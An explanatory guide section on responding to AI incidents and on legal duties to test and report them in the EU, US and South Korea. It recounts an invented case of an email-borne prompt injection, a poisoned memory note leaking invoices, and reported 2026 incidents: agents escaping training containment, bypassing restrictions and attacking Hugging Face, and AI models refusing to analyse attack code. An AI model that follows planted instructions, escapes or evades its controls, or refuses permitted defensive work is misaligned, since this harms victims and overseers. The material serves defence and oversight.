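| Incident | Contain | Find out | Remove the cause | Restart when |
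|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Disable the tool that carried out the attack; quarantine the planted text | Which sessions read the text, and what they did afterwards | Delete every copy, including saved notes; narrow the permission it used | The tool refuses the harmful action, and varied attacks do no damage |
| Poisoned documents or training data | Cut off the source; stop training; withdraw any affected model | When the data changed, and which answers and models used it | Restore clean documents and rebuild the index; retrain from clean data or return to an earlier model | The data matches a trusted copy, and the known trigger has no effect |
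| Leaked data or stolen weights | Close the route; cancel the keys; save the access logs | What left, when, and whom it affects | Repair the access controls; replace any secrets in the stolen material | The route is closed, and the remaining protections do not depend on secrecy |
| Compromised dependency | Isolate the machines that installed it; stop automatic updates | Which machines ran the bad version, and which keys they held | Rebuild from trusted versions; replace every exposed key | Installed files match trusted fingerprints, and the old keys fail |
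| Agent acting outside its limits | Stop the agent and its queued jobs; do not retry the task | Every action it took, compared with the task it had | Reverse unwanted changes; repair the limit that failed | The limit holds when testers attack it |

Deleting a poisoned document from the training data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, but that is not a good enough reason to put the model back into service. Even if a search finds the trigger, the attacker could have planted a second one.

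Nobody can recall stolen weights, and attacks the thief develops using them may also work on the owner's next model. The owner should repeat its tests, assuming attackers know everything about the model, and move important protections into ordinary software. Quick notification does more good after a data leak than after a theft of weights, because the people affected by a leak may be able to protect themselves.

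If a compromised package has stolen keys, staff should issue new ones from a machine that never ran the package, or the thief may collect the replacements too. They also need to check how the old keys were used between the theft and their cancellation.

When an agent exceeds its limits, the provider may notice before the deployer does. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, explains what to do when OpenAI's monitoring stops an agent. The developer's software should send no further actions for that conversation and not retry automatically. The developer should keep the request and response identifiers and the tool calls, and the person responsible for the task should review any changes already made. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor catches it. A stopped agent may also leave a job half done, for example with only one of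 two account records changed.

### The invoice assistant sends invoices to a stranger

The following incident is invented. After the repairs described earlier, the assistant needs approval before it sends an automatic reply to a new address. When a clerk is using the assistant, it can write to anyone without approval, because the developers assumed that the clerk would notice any problem.

On Monday afternoon, a clerk asks an AI assistant to summarize a supplier's email. A thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox and hidden an instruction in the email. The assistant writes a good summary, but it also follows the instruction and sends invoices to the thief. The log starts on Tuesday, so it has no record of the attack.

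| Time | What people know, and from which record | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A supplier phones to say that a stranger has quoted its invoice numbers. The mail server's log lists two messages from the assistant to an unknown address. | The head of accounts holds the assistant's outgoing mail. Clerks will check and send its drafts. |
| 09:15 | The mail log lists nothing from the assistant after 09:04. | The engineer on duty confirms that the hold works. The head of security becomes incident commander and rates the incident 3 out of 4. |
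| 10:00 | The settings log lists no changes since Monday. | The engineer copies the memory, index, settings and logs. The commander asks the provider to preserve its records. |
| 11:00 | Session records link the first message to Monday's summary. The stored email contains the hidden instruction, and the summary does not mention the invoices. | The commander confirms the attack and quarantines the email. The head of accounts calls the supplier on a known number, so that it can secure its mailbox. |
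| 12:00 | Tool calls list 31 invoices from four suppliers as attachments. The clerk's session could have opened every contract, but the search log lists none. | The commander keeps the rating at 3. A lawyer checks which notifications are due. The head of accounts warns all four suppliers. |
| 13:00 | The memory log contains a note with the thief's address, saved during Monday's session. Another clerk's session read the note and sent the second message. | The commander switches memory off. The engineer searches for other copies of the address. |
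| 15:00 | In an isolated copy, the first ten replays do nothing. Over 150 replays, the assistant writes to the thief nine times. Without the hidden text, it never does. | The commander decides that every message to a new address will need approval, whoever is using the assistant. |
| 17:00 | A developer has changed the mail tool. A tester sends it 40 direct requests with new addresses, and it holds them all for approval. | The commander keeps the hold overnight, because nobody has yet tried varied attacks on the repair. |
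| Wednesday, 11:00 | In 300 attempts with varied emails, the model tries to write to the thief 17 times. The tool holds all 17 messages. The assistant handles ordinary mail as well as before. | The commander restores automatic replies to known addresses. Memory stays off until the engineer has restored and checked Sunday's copy. |

The company stopped the assistant's outgoing mail about two hours before it confirmed the attack. If the head of accounts had waited for confirmation, the assistant could have read the false note in more clerks' sessions and sent out more invoices. Quarantining the original email would not have been enough, because the note in memory could still have led the assistant to send invoices to the thief.

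The 40 direct requests are good evidence that the new approval rule works. The 17 held messages are further evidence, because they show that the rule stops the theft even when the model follows a planted instruction. If the model had never tried to write to the thief, the 300 attempts would not have tested the rule, only the model.

The commander also needs evidence that the attacker's text is gone. The engineer can search the live memory, index and caches for the address and the hidden instruction, then repeat the request that brought up the false note. For the next month, an alert should go off if a message reaches a new address without a matching approval.

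The model is as easy to fool as it was on Monday, so the finance director and the head of security have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including the chance that a clerk approves a bad message. The thief still has 31 real invoices, which could make a false one very convincing. Accounts should confirm any new bank details for these four suppliers by phone, even if the request looks normal.

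### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had to respond in a similar way during its own research, although no outside attacker was involved. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the public internet and contacted a chatbot there.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. August's rule would have allowed staff 30 minutes. After any stop command, someone should check that the activity has stopped, as the engineer did with the invoice assistant's mail.

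After stopping that run, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its reasoning. OpenAI's safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the network restrictions had failed. Stopping only the affected run would have left exposed any others that relied on the same restrictions.

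北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running during the pause, and that OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than its earlier ones. A company with one assistant and no separate research systems would find a pause this broad much harder to accept.

Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and attack the containment again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models for this attack, and that they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

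OpenAI never resumed the affected run. It planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, although the old run's training had already penalised this kind of escape. Abandoning a run wastes a lot of computing, but it avoids building on a model that may have learned to look for ways to escape. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

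In November, OpenAI described a new halt system for its research in *Control Room*, which says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. The halt system then marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks its status and refuses. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because stored authorisations remain valid until they expire.

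If the halt system breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the system works again. This "fail-closed" design prevents a model from running without a working stop control, though a fault in the halt system can therefore stop OpenAI's frontier research. Training also now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

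The 35 seconds do not include the time to notice a problem and decide to stop. In September, a person took up to 18 minutes to acknowledge the alert, so a working halt system could have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of two and a half hours, if that person had decided immediately. Stopping the output does not undo anything the model has already done.

The company with the invoice assistant could build a small version of this system. Before sending each message, the mail tool would check a stop list that the assistant cannot change, and it would send nothing if it could not read the list. If the list failed, the clerks would have to send the drafts themselves until someone repaired it.

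## Legal duties to test and to report incidents

A company may have three separate kinds of legal duty: to test a system before or during its use, to report an incident to an authority, and to tell the people affected. Which of these apply usually depends more on the company's industry, the data involved and the harm done than on the AI.

### Who has to test

The EU's AI Act puts its most explicit testing duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to evaluate such a model by state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the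 model against theft and attack. *Recital 114* (European Commission), part of the Act's preamble, calls for testing in particular before the model first goes on the market, and allows the testers to be internal or independent.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act does not specify how many attempts a test must include or what success rate is acceptable. Static tests have predicted the results of adaptive tests badly, so a provider that ran only a static test set would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

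The Act will also require testing of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Providers will have to protect these systems against attacks such as data poisoning and evasion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some untested designs could remain on sale for years.

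Most companies that only use AI have neither duty, but an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires them to have a process for regularly testing the security of personal data where the risk justifies it. The GDPR covers the invoice assistant because it handles names and bank details, and is probably the only law that requires testing it. Financial firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, and firms selected by supervisors must also undergo realistic test attacks on their live systems, usually every three years.

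The United States has no general federal duty to test AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and then to do what they published. A developer with a weak plan can therefore comply by following it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. The Korean government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

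### Who must report, and by when

Several of these rules changed in 2026, so a company should have a lawyer confirm the current text before relying on an entry.

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
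| EU: providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A serious incident | The national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU: any organisation that decides how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for people |
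| EU: medium and large organisations in sectors covered by NIS2, such as energy and health, and some smaller ones | A significant incident | The national cybersecurity response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU: financial firms, under DORA | A major computer-related incident | The financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours; a final report a month after that |
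| California: developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York: large developers of frontier models, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's new AI office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US: operators of critical infrastructure, once a final federal rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment |
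| California: businesses holding residents' data | Theft of unencrypted data of listed kinds | The people affected; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days; 15 days after telling people |
| South Korea: organisations holding personal data | A loss, theft or leak | The people affected; the data protection commission for large leaks, sensitive data or outside intrusions | 72 hours |

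### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For the most capable models, the Act says only that providers must report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, turns this into numbers:

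| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep their records for five years. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that has not signed must still report, but has no fixed deadline.

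An alarming incident may not fit any row of the table. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes an incident in which nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but neither it nor the Commission has said which duty the report was filed under. The Next Web concludes that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline.

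The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* explains that the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that waits until it can fully explain the model's behaviour might miss the 15-day limit.

The 2026 regulation postponed this duty indirectly. It delayed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems. Reporting is in a different part, but no system can be high-risk until the definition applies. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* therefore gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting. Older guides that give August 2026 are out of date. Under the regulation, a company that makes both a model and the high-risk system built on it will also usually report to the AI Office instead of a national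 authority.

### Data protection, NIS2 and DORA

The older EU rules apply whether or not the attacker was a person. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, notes that the GDPR defines a breach by the security failure and its effects, and that the definition includes accidents. An agent that accidentally sends personal data to the wrong address can therefore cause a breach without any attacker.

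The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Its first report may be little more than a description of what happened and what it has done so far, and it can supply missing details later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and dropping the requirement to report breaches that pose no high risk, but the limit remains 72 hours unless such a change becomes law.

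HSF Kramer advises companies to assume that several reporting deadlines apply at once. A bank whose AI assistant leaked customers' records could have to report to its financial supervisor within hours and to the data protection authority within three days. It would not normally have to file a third report under NIS2, because DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial firms. Companies that sell software in the EU may also be subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

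### American laws

According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if somebody is hurt.

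The fourth kind of incident does not require an injury. The model must use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the attack on Hugging Face arguably did not meet these conditions. The agents bypassed restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide it. The agents' evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

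The two authors object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, with periodic reports for all but the most urgent cases. This is sensible because a short form takes a large developer very little effort. However, "unexpected" is about as hard to define as "deceptive", and the authors accept that a regulator would need power to refine the rules.

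CIRCIA, the 2022 federal critical-infrastructure law, left the details to CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours does not apply until a final rule takes effect, so operators should check whether one has before adding the duty to a response plan. The proposed rule would cover an attack on an AI system only if it substantially affected the operator.

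Breach-notification laws affect far more companies. Every state has one, and New York and California both give companies 30 days to notify people. Each law lists the kinds of data it covers. Many of these lists predate AI assistants and focus on data useful for identity theft, such as social security numbers. As a result, leaking a year of someone's private correspondence through an assistant could trigger fewer duties than leaking one driving licence number.

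### The invoice-assistant incident

Suppose the company is a furniture wholesaler in the Netherlands with 120 employees. The 31 stolen invoices contain the names and work email addresses of suppliers' staff. One of the four suppliers is a self-employed carpenter, whose invoices also show a home address and a personal bank account number.

| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | No. The company did not build the model, and the harm is far below a serious incident. |
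| AI Act, high-risk systems | No. Invoice processing is not on the list, and the rules have not started to apply. |
| GDPR, report to the authority | Yes. A thief has personal data and could use it for fraud. |
| GDPR, telling people | Probably for the carpenter; less clearly for the suppliers' staff. |
| NIS2 | No. Furniture wholesale is not a covered sector. |
| DORA | No. The company is not a financial firm. |

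It is safer to treat the company as aware of the breach from 09:00 on Tuesday, when a supplier phoned and the mail log listed two messages to a stranger, though the company could argue for noon, when the logs listed the attached invoices. Counting from 09:00, the report is due by 09:00 on Friday. By then the company has repaired and tested the mail tool, so it can send a nearly complete report.

The head of accounts gave the most useful warning by phoning all four suppliers on Tuesday. The carpenter should also get a letter explaining what the thief has, how it might be used and whom to contact. The supplier whose mailbox the thief took over must assess its own breach and has its own 72-hour reporting deadline.

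The answers depend on the company's location and business. A food wholesaler of the same size would come under NIS2, though an incident involving 31 invoices would probably not count as significant. In California, the company might not have to notify anyone, because a bank account number generally triggers the duty only together with a code or password that gives access to the account. In South Korea, it would have to tell the people affected within 72 hours. It might also have to tell the commission, but that could depend on whether an instruction hidden in an email counts as an intrusion even though the thief never logged in.

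### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission first used the AI Act's new powers after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in summer 2026. Borak reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was examining OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments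 they cannot escape.

These requests are not yet formal proceedings. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A formal case could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

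The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the duty to report serious incidents is tied to market access. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never released. On this reading, a developer does not have to report an accident with an unreleased model to the AI Office, however serious the accident is.

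One of the three main replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) notes, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which is part of the preamble, gives the Commission's position some support because it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and development happens mostly before release. Courts can use a preamble to interpret the law, but a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

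The models involved may provide a stronger reply. HSF Kramer records two, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, its provider had to assess and reduce the model's risks, and it is harder to describe everything Sol did as pre-market research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

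*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined a related question before the attacks. It sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, along with the objections. No court has settled these questions. The case for the exemption looks strong for a model that was never released, and weaker for a developer whose released model took part in the attacks. If the Commission loses the argument, legislators could amend the Act, and MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether it needs an update.

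Other laws may apply to the companies even if the AI Act does not. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, prosecutors would have to show what a person knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent chose the target. The law firm HSF Kramer expects compensation claims to be less difficult, because a court can ask whether the company designed and safeguarded its test carefully enough. The firm advises developers to record which safeguards were in place and why.

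### Sharing incidents voluntarily

Because mandatory reporting has these gaps, much of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from companies that chose to publish. According to HSF Kramer, for example, Hugging Face revealed that commercial AI models had refused to analyse its attackers' code. Meghnagi and colleagues warn about such refusals, which no reporting form would have covered. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used.

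Companies can also share incidents without publishing them. MITRE runs a scheme in which members submit AI incidents and receive anonymised data from others. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss incidents that companies kept private.

Companies have good reasons to withhold information about incidents. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer who volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one who says little. A detailed account may also help somebody suing the company, reveal trade secrets or show other attackers what works. With AI systems, the evidence often consists of prompts full of customers' data, which the company may have no right to share. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies, including competitors.

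The Commission's guidance says that a serious-incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Arnold and Llerena suggest clear confidentiality rules and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report, but it makes reports harder to check, and two companies may describe the same attack without anyone noticing.

The company with the invoice assistant could share a useful account without naming anyone. It could describe how a note in the assistant's memory caused a second leak and how often the attack worked in replays. Other companies could test for the same weakness the next day without needing the text of the email.
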